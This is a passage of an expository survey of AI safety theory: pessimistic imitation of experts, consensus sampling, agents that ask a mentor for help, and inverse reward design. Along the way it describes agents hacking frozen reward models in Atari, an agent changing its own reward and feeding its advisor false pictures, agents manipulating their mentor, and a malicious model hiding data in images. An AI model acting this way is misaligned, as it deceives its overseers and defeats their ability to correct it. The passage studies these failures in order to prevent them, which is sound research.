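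Their toy example did much better. An imitator learned to pass on restaurant preferences for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Only about 12,300 of those steps involved a client, so it asked in roughly 4% of the cases that mattered. No client left, but the candidate models included the true one. The theory also assumes this, and it is unrealistic for a human expert.

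Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the imitator, discussed whether the number of requests could ever be acceptable. One imagined N equally likely models and N dangerous decisions. On each decision, either exactly one wrong model considers a good-looking action catastrophic, with a different action each time, or all the wrong models agree on a catastrophe. The imitator can't tell the decisions apart beforehand, so it has to ask every time, and the number of requests grows with 1/w. The post's author agreed that the imitator can't do better in the worst case, but thought the case far-fetched because most wrong models initially make mistakes on ordinary data, so each observation eliminates a large share of them.

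Another commenter sketched a method that needs fewer requests. It assumes that the expert is deterministic and chooses between two actions, that the true model has a weight of at least δ, and that all the malicious models together have at most ε. The learner asks the expert only when the total weights of the models favouring each action differ by less than ε. Each request then eliminates about half of the remaining weight until little more than ε is left. After that, each request eliminates at least one model. This takes roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 1,020 instead of up to a billion. The first commenter accepted the argument but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and added that running so many models at every step could take far too much computation.

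A further difficulty arises when an optimiser uses the pessimistic copy, because Cohen and colleagues' limit is for an imitator acting by itself. An agent seeking reward may deliberately enter unusual situations, where the plausible models disagree more.

### Approximating the pessimistic copy

Nobody can run the exact method, and the four researchers leave a practical approximation as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the weights alone. They used the same set to guard against harm, forbidding any action whose chance of disaster was too high under any plausible model. In a simulated game with ten levers, where too large a reward ended the game in an explosion, they could compute the set exactly. With α close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate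 values of α, it did about as well as a simpler guard that used the average of the models.

One shortcut is to train several models and take the minimum over them. The four researchers consider this a possible first step, but would not rely on it where a catastrophe could happen without a strong argument that the models cover all plausible views of the expert. Models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

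Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a workable method of this type for a different problem, in which some of the models may be malicious. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. The strictest form returns that answer with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it divided by the models' average, and otherwise abstains. It therefore returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does. A looser form replaces the lowest probability with the average of the s lowest and makes up to R attempts. Its chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, under any definition of unsafe.

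A test of the looser form used three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time when allowed one attempt and never when allowed four. The test was easy because the malicious source gave its own pictures a probability of one, which made them stand out.

Long texts are much harder because even harmless models may overlap very little in the probabilities they give to whole answers. If the plausible models of an expert disagree about only 1% of the probability at each token, a pessimistic imitator gets through 1,000 tokens without asking the expert in about 1 of every 23,000 attempts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers, and they mostly leave ways of increasing the overlap to future work. *Towards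 Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the algorithm by recording, after failed attempts, how likely the answers were to pass, to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

Some training methods do the opposite of the proposed repair. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens the penalty wherever the base model is unsure, and finds that this helps a model explore when learning to add longer numbers. Exploring there is sensible if the reward is correct, but if it is wrong, the weaker penalty gives the agent the most freedom where the copy gives the least information about what the expert would do.

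### What the restriction costs a capable agent

An agent limited to what an expert might do can still outperform her by choosing her best actions more consistently and combining ordinary steps in ways she never has. In the 20-step problem, where the base policy gets each step right half the time, an agent can succeed every time with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

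The restriction rules out strategies that need a step no expert would take. Some of these would be valuable, such as an unfamiliar way to cure a disease, but a KL penalty discourages them just as it does dangerous ones. The four researchers accept this limitation. They hope for performance clearly above human level and not catastrophic, and say they have no plan for reaching the best performance possible.

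*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent stay close to the expert. The agent maximises reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor when a new situation makes it expect a large loss.

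## Asking the expert for help during learning

An agent that can hand control to a mentor needs a rule for when to do so. Asking at every step leaves every decision to the mentor, but an agent that never asks can find traps only by falling into them. Work published since 2019 proves that an agent can ask less and less often and still do about as well as its mentor, but the proofs make quite different assumptions about the mentor, the environment and the reward.

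### The loop

All the agents below repeat the same steps.

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It decides whether to ask the mentor.
3. If it asks, it sees which action the mentor would take. In some versions the mentor takes that action directly.
4. The agent or the mentor acts, and the environment moves to a new state.
5. The agent updates its estimates, using the mentor's action if it asked.

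Unlike in DAgger, the answer comes before the action, so it can prevent a mistake that nobody could undo.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a litter-collecting robot has 100 steps left. It collects one piece of litter per step on its usual path. It could collect two per step on the far side of a frozen pond, but there is a 10% chance that the ice won't hold, in which case the robot sinks and collects nothing more. A mentor knows whether the ice is safe, but the robot loses the equivalent of c pieces of litter if it asks her.

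- If the robot stays on its path, it collects 100 pieces.
- If it crosses without asking, it collects 0.9 × 200 = 180 on average.
- If it asks and crosses only when the ice is safe, it gets 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 − c = 190 − c.

The robot should ask if c is below 10. More generally, if the ice breaks with probability p and H steps remain, a question is worth the smaller of pH and (1 − p)H. Asking may save the robot from sinking when p is small, or reveal a safe crossing it would otherwise have passed up when p is large. With 10,000 steps left and c = 10, the robot should ask even if the chance of sinking is only slightly above 0.1%.

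The right value for c depends heavily on who is answering and what the system does. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) therefore leaves it out of the reward. The researchers put trained agents into versions of the video game CoinRun where they are known to pursue the wrong goal. The agents ask for help when a measure of their uncertainty is high, and the researchers compare performance at different percentages of steps spent asking.

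The robot at the pond knew the odds and knew that its mentor was right. Deciding when to ask is harder when the robot doesn't know the odds or whether its mentor is right.

### An advisor who only has to be sane

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. The advisor has to meet two conditions, which Kosoy calls being ε-sane:

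- She never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward still achievable in the long run.
- In every state, she takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

This can be a very mediocre advisor. If nothing in the environment is dangerous, someone who acts at random qualifies.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose the action. After every step, the agent updates its probabilities and drops any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

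Suppose the robot passes the pond every day and considers it equally likely that the ice is safe or unsafe. If the ice is safe, the advisor crosses 20% of the time. If it is unsafe, she never does. Whenever the robot is about to cross, it has to delegate to her, because she would never cross unsafe ice. If she crosses even once, the robot knows the ice is safe. Each time she stays on the path, the odds that the ice is safe fall by a factor of 0.8, and with a threshold of 5% the robot gives up on crossing after 14 such answers. If the ice is safe, there is still a 4% chance that she stays on the path 14 times in a row and the robot gives up on crossing by mistake.

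The agent asks a limited number of questions because each one is informative. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor might take an action, so her choice helps to tell them apart, and the agent has only a limited amount to learn from a finite list of hypotheses.

With a discount factor of γ, the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that the average reward it loses per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4), with high probability. Lengthening the planning horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million therefore cuts the loss per step to a tenth and requires only ten times as many delegations. The designers have to choose the algorithm's settings in advance for a particular horizon. Both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100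 times as many hypotheses make the bounds at least 1,000 times as large.

The loss here is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor. This is why the advisor has to take an optimal action occasionally. For example, if she never crossed safe ice, the agent could never learn that it was safe.

The method relies on the reward being right. In the original park, the advisor might knock over the bin. Once Kosoy's agent had learned this, it would knock the bin over every time.

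### States that corrupt the advice and the reward

An earlier version of the theorem allows for *corrupt* states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward is reliable. For example, the park might have a shed where the robot can change its own litter count and send the advisor false pictures.

The bound on lost reward stays at the same order if three further conditions hold. While she is uncorrupted, the advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state, and there must always be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid one. The agent's hypotheses must also agree about the reward in uncorrupted states.

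The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single state where the reward is zero forever, so corruption becomes just another trap. The robot doesn't have to recognise that something is wrong with the shed, because it avoids any action an uncorrupted advisor would never take.

This requires the advisor to already know how to avoid every corrupt state and every other catastrophe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that people build to prevent catastrophes they couldn't prevent themselves.

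### Leaving exploration to the mentor

A finite list of hypotheses leaves out most of what could happen in the real world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that can't rule out any environment a computer could simulate. They first prove that thorough exploration is fatal for such agents.

An agent that must eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it is in, in every computable environment, can never stop exploring, because in some of those environments trying a neglected action once more leads to maximum reward forever. If the real environment offers no way to get maximum reward forever, every event the agent remains able to cause will eventually happen, including its own destruction. The agent can avoid causing an event only by losing the ability to cause it, which the paper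 calls incapacitation.

Their alternative, *Mentee*, explores only by deferring to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and possible mentor policies, and defers more often when it expects to learn more by deferring. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring goes to zero. Its predictions of what the mentor would earn also become accurate, so it switches to acting as the mentor would if that is better. With probability 1, its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from the same position. This guarantee assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, but it doesn't assume that the mentor performs well.

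Comparing Mentee with its mentor from the same position is a lenient test. Even a robot at the bottom of the pond passes, because the mentor could do no better from there. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the paper notes that Mentee can still fall into a trap by acting on a wrong prediction. The theorem also gives no bound on how long "eventually" may take.

Mentee did well in a small test on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because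 the mentor never made a dangerous mistake and Mentee's hypotheses suited the mentor's behaviour.

### An agent that avoids the unprecedented

Mentee can misjudge an action that nobody has tried. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that assumes the worst. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient on KL divergence.) The agent defers to its mentor if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, or if the mentor would do sufficiently better according to randomly sampled models of the world and the mentor.

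Like Mentee, it eventually matches its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. It also has a safety guarantee about any event E that has never happened, such as the robot going out on the ice. The argument uses a twin, as in the theorem about learned copies of an expert.

1. Take the true model of the world and build a twin that is identical until E happens. After that, the reward in the twin is zero forever.
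2. As before, the ratio of their weights stays fixed until E happens.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers.
4. Any policy that would cause E on the next step then has a worst case of zero. The agent either picks something else or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, defers to the mentor.

The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's starting weight. If w is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to bring this bound down to 1%. Letting the agent watch the mentor for a long time first would help, because the true model and its twin gain weight together. The proof assumes that the agent's class of models contains the twin and that real rewards are always above some positive minimum.

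The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. But harmless new events have twins too, so the agent is just as reluctant to plant a tree if nobody has planted one before. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that it wasn't clear to him how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. It might defer to the expert all the time.

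Another gap is that the agent can bring an unprecedented event so close that the mentor causes it by acting normally. In an example from the paper, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices aren't those of a fair coin. That is itself an unprecedented event, and the agent is very unlikely to take the step that causes it. The final step must therefore usually come from the mentor, when an ordinary coin toss happens to land on heads. Gradual damage could happen the same way. A robot might wear down a lawn almost to the point where it can't recover, then defer to a mentor who finishes the damage by walking across it as she always has.

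The protection also ends once the event has happened. If the litter collector knocks over the bin even once while the agent is deferring to her, the theorem no longer rules out the agent knocking it over every day.

### Ask constantly or almost surely fail

The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent both rely on Bayesian calculations that are usually impossible to carry out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of similarity between situations. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

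The main assumption is *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the choice she would make there. If the two situations are a distance x apart, using her answer from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lx, for some constant L.

This isn't enough by itself. The paper proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, then in the worst case the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The result holds even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

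The construction describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. There are two actions, and which one is right varies independently from section to section. The wrong action is slightly dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so both actions are safe where two sections meet, even if the right action changes there.

Suppose L = 1 and an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, which are divided into 10,000 sections. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps, and it guesses wrong on half of them. A wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. But over 450,000 wrong guesses, the expected number of catastrophes is 11.25, and the chance of avoiding them all is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

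More questions would solve this problem, but the adversary could respond with more sections. It can't use too many, because narrower sections make each mistake less dangerous. With a million sections, the agent would survive about 88% of the time. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps.

The agent is helpless here because the mentor's answers have no pattern. It can do much better if her policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "cross if the ice is thicker than x" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule allows crossing thinner ice but not thicker ice. If the VC dimension is finite and situations don't concentrate too heavily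 in any small region, there is an algorithm for which both the added risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows. If the class instead has finite *Littlestone dimension*, this holds even when an adversary picks each situation.

The algorithm combines two ideas. A standard learning method keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake cheap.

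### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot that always stays on its path avoids catastrophe but may collect very little litter. Plaut and colleagues added reward in their 2025 paper, which describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Their agent gets one run with no resets, in an environment that may have infinitely many states and irreversible changes. The mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class that is simple in the same sense as before, and local generalisation now applies to the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Regret here compares the agent with the mentor from the start of the run, so if the agent sinks and the mentor does not, the lost reward counts towards regret at every later step.

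The proof turns a standard learning algorithm into a safe one in three stages. To illustrate them, we use a run of a million steps, states described by a single number between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a very simple class of rules, ignoring constants and logarithms.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** If a standard algorithm saw the mentor's action after every step, it would make about one mistake in total. Suppose it asks at only 31,600 random steps and learns from those. It still makes about one mistake on them, but they are a random sample of all the steps, so over the whole run it makes about 1,000,000/31,600 = 32.
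2. **From occasional questions to avoiding catastrophe.** Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest state in which the mentor gave the answer it is about to use. If that state is more than 0.001 away, it asks. An action it takes without asking therefore adds at most 0.001 to the risk, and 32 mistakes add at most 0.032. The extra questions number a couple of thousand at most, because that is enough to cover the range from 0 to 1 for both actions.
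3. **From avoiding catastrophe to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same, but the analysis now counts ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have been as a "catastrophe". The chance of this at any given step is at most 0.032. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 32,000 over the run by being in worse states, plus about 32 by taking worse actions in the states it reaches.

So it gets within about 3% of the mentor's reward and asks on about 3% of steps. In n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

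T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

The exponent is below 1, so both shrink as a share of the run.

This agent never looks at rewards, so it has no explicit reward to hack. The guarantee also holds for any reward function with values in a fixed range, including the true performance V. But the agent only imitates the mentor and decides when to ask for help, so it has no incentive to do better than the mentor. The theorem also assumes that the mentor always does the same thing in the same state, so it doesn't cover a collector who knocks over a bin at random.

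| Approach | Mentor | Environment | Reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Finite, on a finite list of hypotheses | Known and right | Approaches the best policy's reward as the horizon grows, with few questions |
| Mentee and the pessimistic agent | Any policy among the hypotheses, trusted not to cause disasters | Any among the hypotheses | Observed and right | Eventually matches the mentor from wherever the agent is. The pessimistic agent is also unlikely to cause a given unprecedented event by itself |
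| Avoiding catastrophe | Fixed rule from a simple, known class | Similar situations call for similar actions | None | Added risk and share of steps with questions both go to zero |
| Irreversible dynamics | Fixed rule from a simple, known class | Infinitely many states, with similar states responding similarly | Not observed, so any bounded reward | Average regret and share of steps with questions both go to zero |

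### Mentors who are also in unfamiliar territory

Agents ask when a situation is new to them, but it may be new to the mentor as well. Suppose the robot's mentor knows nothing about ice and tells it to cross half the time, whatever the ice is like. Following her advice earns an average of (180 + 100)/2 − c = 140 − c, which is less than the 180 from crossing without asking. The regret bounds still hold, because the mentor would have sunk just as often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

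Asking a mentor what she would do is safer than asking her to approve an action the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never accidentally cause a complicated disaster herself, yet fail to recognise the steps leading to it when an agent proposes them. Their agent only asks what the mentor would do.

Trained agents may also keep following a mentor who has become harmful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured locations in the right order in a simulated 3D world. During training, a partner showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the locations in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, although it could observe its penalties. This shows that an agent can learn to rely on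 a mentor without learning to check whether the mentor is any good, but it isn't a direct test of the theorems, because the agent wasn't choosing when to ask for help.

### What counts as similar

Suppose the mentor crossed the pond in January, when the ice was thick. If the robot compares situations only by location and time of day, the pond looks familiar in March, when the ice is thin, and the robot crosses without asking. The bound on how much harm a mistake can do then gives no protection, because two situations that the robot measures as very similar call for opposite actions.

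Plaut and colleagues argue that the problem in such cases is a poor description of the situation. If a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is much more dangerous than a 3 mm one, a good description would place the two far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest situation in which it asked for help, not the whole description. But the theorem requires those distances to be exactly right, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody knows how to build one. The CoinRun agents instead used measures of their own uncertainty, which can be low even when the agent is wrong.

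Kosoy's agent and Mentee don't need distances, but they have a similar weakness. If ice is always safe under every hypothesis they consider, they have no reason to ask the expert about it.

### The number of dimensions

The robot needed only one number to describe the ice. With more numbers, the space is much larger, and the mentor's answers cover less of it. The table uses the formula for the 2025 result, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

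| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps needed to bring this down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The bound on average regret grows in the same way. With ten dimensions, the theorem is already useless for any feasible run. These are upper limits, so a real agent might do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded demonstrations would help, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. They also say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

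If asking for help is too burdensome, the agent can sometimes do nothing instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. The agent experiments only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which in practice means inputs that aren't too unfamiliar. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. The method works only when abstaining is known to be safe, as it is for a robot that can stay on its path but not for a car in the middle of a junction.

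### Influence on the mentor

An agent might also change what its advisor says. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical forum post, treats this as a form of corruption. In its model, only the advisor knows the reward, and the agent has to learn it from her choices. Corruption includes sabotaging the channel that carries her advice, manipulating her, and causing someone else to take her place.

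The post proves that the agent can obtain nearly all the achievable value as its planning horizon grows, but the proof requires an advisor who is extremely averse to corruption. She must act as though the agent would do the worst possible thing as soon as she became corrupt. The post calls this assumption much too strong, since by then the agent might have learned enough to notice the corruption and carry on without her. It must also be possible to avoid corruption for a long time while losing little value. A commenter noticed that the definition is loose about brief events. An agent that always gets hit in the face with a brick in round 2 counts as able to avoid the hit, provided the brick does no lasting damage. The definition would likewise tolerate an early manipulation that wore off.

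The guarantee of matching a mentor gives less protection. The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent allow the mentor's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, and they compare the agent with the mentor as she is now. If a robot talked its mentor into neglecting half the park, it would then only have to match a mentor who neglects half the park. Both agents also maximise an observed reward, so they have an incentive to mislead the mentor if that would earn them more of it. The pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to mislead her, but its theorem gives no protection once this has happened before.

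Both papers on similar situations avoid the problem by assuming that the mentor's rule is fixed before the run starts and that her answer depends only on the current situation. Real people's answers also depend on what they have heard and whom they trust. To model such a mentor, the designers would have to include the whole conversation in the situation, which would add a great many dimensions.

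## Inferring the goal from both signals when either may be wrong

An agent that asks a mentor for help learns what she would do, but not what she is trying to achieve. If it could infer her goal, it could pursue that goal better than she does and notice when the written reward conflicts with it. Goal-inference methods therefore treat both the demonstrations and the written reward as fallible evidence about true performance, V.

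### Combining the evidence

The agent starts with a set of candidate goals, each a different version of V. After seeing the demonstrations D and the written reward U, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(V | D, U) ∝ P(V) × P(D | V) × P(U | V)

The first factor is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The second is the probability that an expert with this goal would have produced these demonstrations, and the third is the probability that designers with this goal would have written U. Multiplying the last two assumes that, for a given goal, mistakes in the demonstrations and mistakes in the reward are independent.

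Suppose there are two candidate goals, "collect litter" and "collect litter without doing damage", and the agent considers them equally likely. The demonstrations show a collector leaving full bins alone, which has a probability of 0.9 if she cares about damage and 0.01 if she doesn't. Suppose also that designers write a reward that matches their goal with probability 0.9, and one that matches the other goal with probability 0.01.

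| Written reward | Litter only | Litter without damage | Posterior for "without damage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 98.9% |
| Penalises damage | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 99.99% |
| Counts litter only | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0045 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0045 | 50% |

When the sources agree, the odds rise from 90:1 to 8,100:1. When they conflict, the posterior returns to 50%, but under either goal something with a one-in-a-hundred chance must have happened, which suggests that one of the likelihoods is wrong. Here it is probably the 0.01 chance that a designer who cares about damage forgets to mention it. If that chance is actually 30%, the posterior probability that the designer cares about damage is 97%.

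For the demonstrations, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the standard formula

P(action a in state s | V) ∝ exp(b · Q(s, a))

where Q is the total reward that follows from the action if V is the goal, and b is the *rationality parameter*. With b = 0 the expert acts at random. If one of two actions is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time with b = 1 and 99.3% of the time with b = 5. *MAVRL* (2026) infers a single reward from several types of feedback in this way, with a separate likelihood for each type.

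### Where the designers tested the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed an early model of the other likelihood, P(U | V). Designers usually adjust a reward until the agent behaves well in the environments they have in mind. The reward is then good evidence about what they want in those environments, but may be no evidence at all about situations that never came up. The formula is

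P(U | V) ∝ exp(b · true return from optimising U in the training environment)

To turn this into a probability, the agent has to divide by a total over all the rewards the designers might have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) therefore assumes the agent knows this set of rewards and how an agent would behave under each. One shortcut is to work out how an agent would behave under U in the training environment and treat that behaviour as b demonstrations from an expert.

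Suppose the designers chose between U, which counts litter, and V, which also penalises damage, and tested their choice in a park with no full bins. Both rewards lead to action 3 there, so the designers were equally likely to write either one, whatever their goal. The agent therefore learns nothing from U about knocking over bins (action 4).

Even with those beliefs, the agent may knock over the bin if it maximises expected reward. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that damage doesn't matter, action 4 has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which is better than 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the agent sample rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. Adding a constant to a reward changes its values but not which behaviour is best, so the agent needs a common reference point to decide which reward is worst. The best reference point in their tests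 was the average behaviour from the training environment.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests this in "Lavaland", a grid where a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had never considered. The robot using inverse reward design avoided the lava more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot using inverse reward design couldn't tell which sensor's reading the designer meant to reward, and it went to a target that both recognised. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into known types. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one patch of lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot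 found it harder to infer which rewards fitted the designer's choice and how uncertain to be about them.

A drawback of this caution, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that a robot that avoids everything new will also avoid new things that are valuable, such as a giant pot of gold.

The failure is more serious if the training environment contained the problem and the designers missed it. Suppose the training park had a full bin. With b = 1, the agent calculates that designers who cared about damage would have written U with a probability of only about 2 in 10¹⁹, because optimising it there gives a true return of −40 instead of 3. The agent becomes almost certain that the designers don't mind the damage, when in fact they overlooked it.

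*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes reward design easier by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment. The agent treats all of these rewards as evidence about the same goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes the reward is imperfect and uses uncertainty as a sign of where it may be wrong, rather than trying to recover the true goal exactly.

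### When the sources conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) starts from a case where Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. A method that learns from what she says will be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from her choices will be confident that she wants cake, so at least one will be confidently wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods then gives every goal a very low value, and the result after rescaling depends on small probabilities that nobody estimated carefully.

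Averaging the two rewards is no better, because it hides the conflict. In another of their examples, an assistant can book Alice a flight for $1 that takes nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours or $9 for one hour. One source indicates that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, and the other indicates the reverse. The average weights dollars and hours equally, so the assistant books the five-hour flight when it would do better to ask her.

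Their method, MIRD (multitask inverse reward design), keeps a range of possible goals:

1. Pick a random proportion, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a set of runs, 30% of them from an agent that optimises the first reward and the rest from one that optimises the second.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with other proportions to get a distribution over rewards.

Every reward in this distribution produces a mixture of the behaviours that the two original rewards produce. An agent following any reward in the distribution therefore does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is weak if one of the originals is terrible. In the park, U is one of the originals, so the agent is guaranteed a true reward of only −40.

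The distribution is more useful for deciding when to stop and ask. In a toy kitchen, the agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent makes dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. A variant called MIRD-IF also allows for both 3s being wrong, in which case Alice would want pasta, so the agent leaves the flour alone. MIRD-IF is safer if both rewards are wrong but less useful if one is right.

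These tests were small, with known dynamics and rewards linear in a few features. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) adds that this and other early ways of combining sources are hard to extend to new kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* handles several kinds, but it combines their likelihoods, so it again depends on each likelihood being roughly right.

### Demonstrations plus comparisons in Atari

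Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games using expert demonstrations and comparisons between clips, without giving the agent the score. The agent first imitated an expert's recorded games, using the pretraining part of DQfD. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, to train a reward model. The agent trained on that reward model while the annotator kept comparing new clips, up to 6,800 comparisons in all. In most runs the annotator was a program with access to the true score.

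Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the finished reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, even though the reward model was already trained. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

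When the reward model keeps learning, an agent that starts using a loophole shows up doing so in its clips, and the annotator marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward was frozen. This is encouraging, but an agent that does lasting damage out of sight differs from an Atari agent, which can exploit a loophole thousands of times without hurting anyone and whose behavior the annotator can see in a short clip.

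### Repairing a written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies the same idea to a reward that designers have already written. It uses the equation V = U + I, where V is the true reward, U is the written reward and I is a correction to be learned. Unlike inverse reward design, the method doesn't assume that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training.

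The agent first optimises the current reward. People then compare its runs with runs from a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and the method uses their answers to fit a correction to the reward. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave the reward for that pair unchanged. If not, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score bad behaviour too highly.

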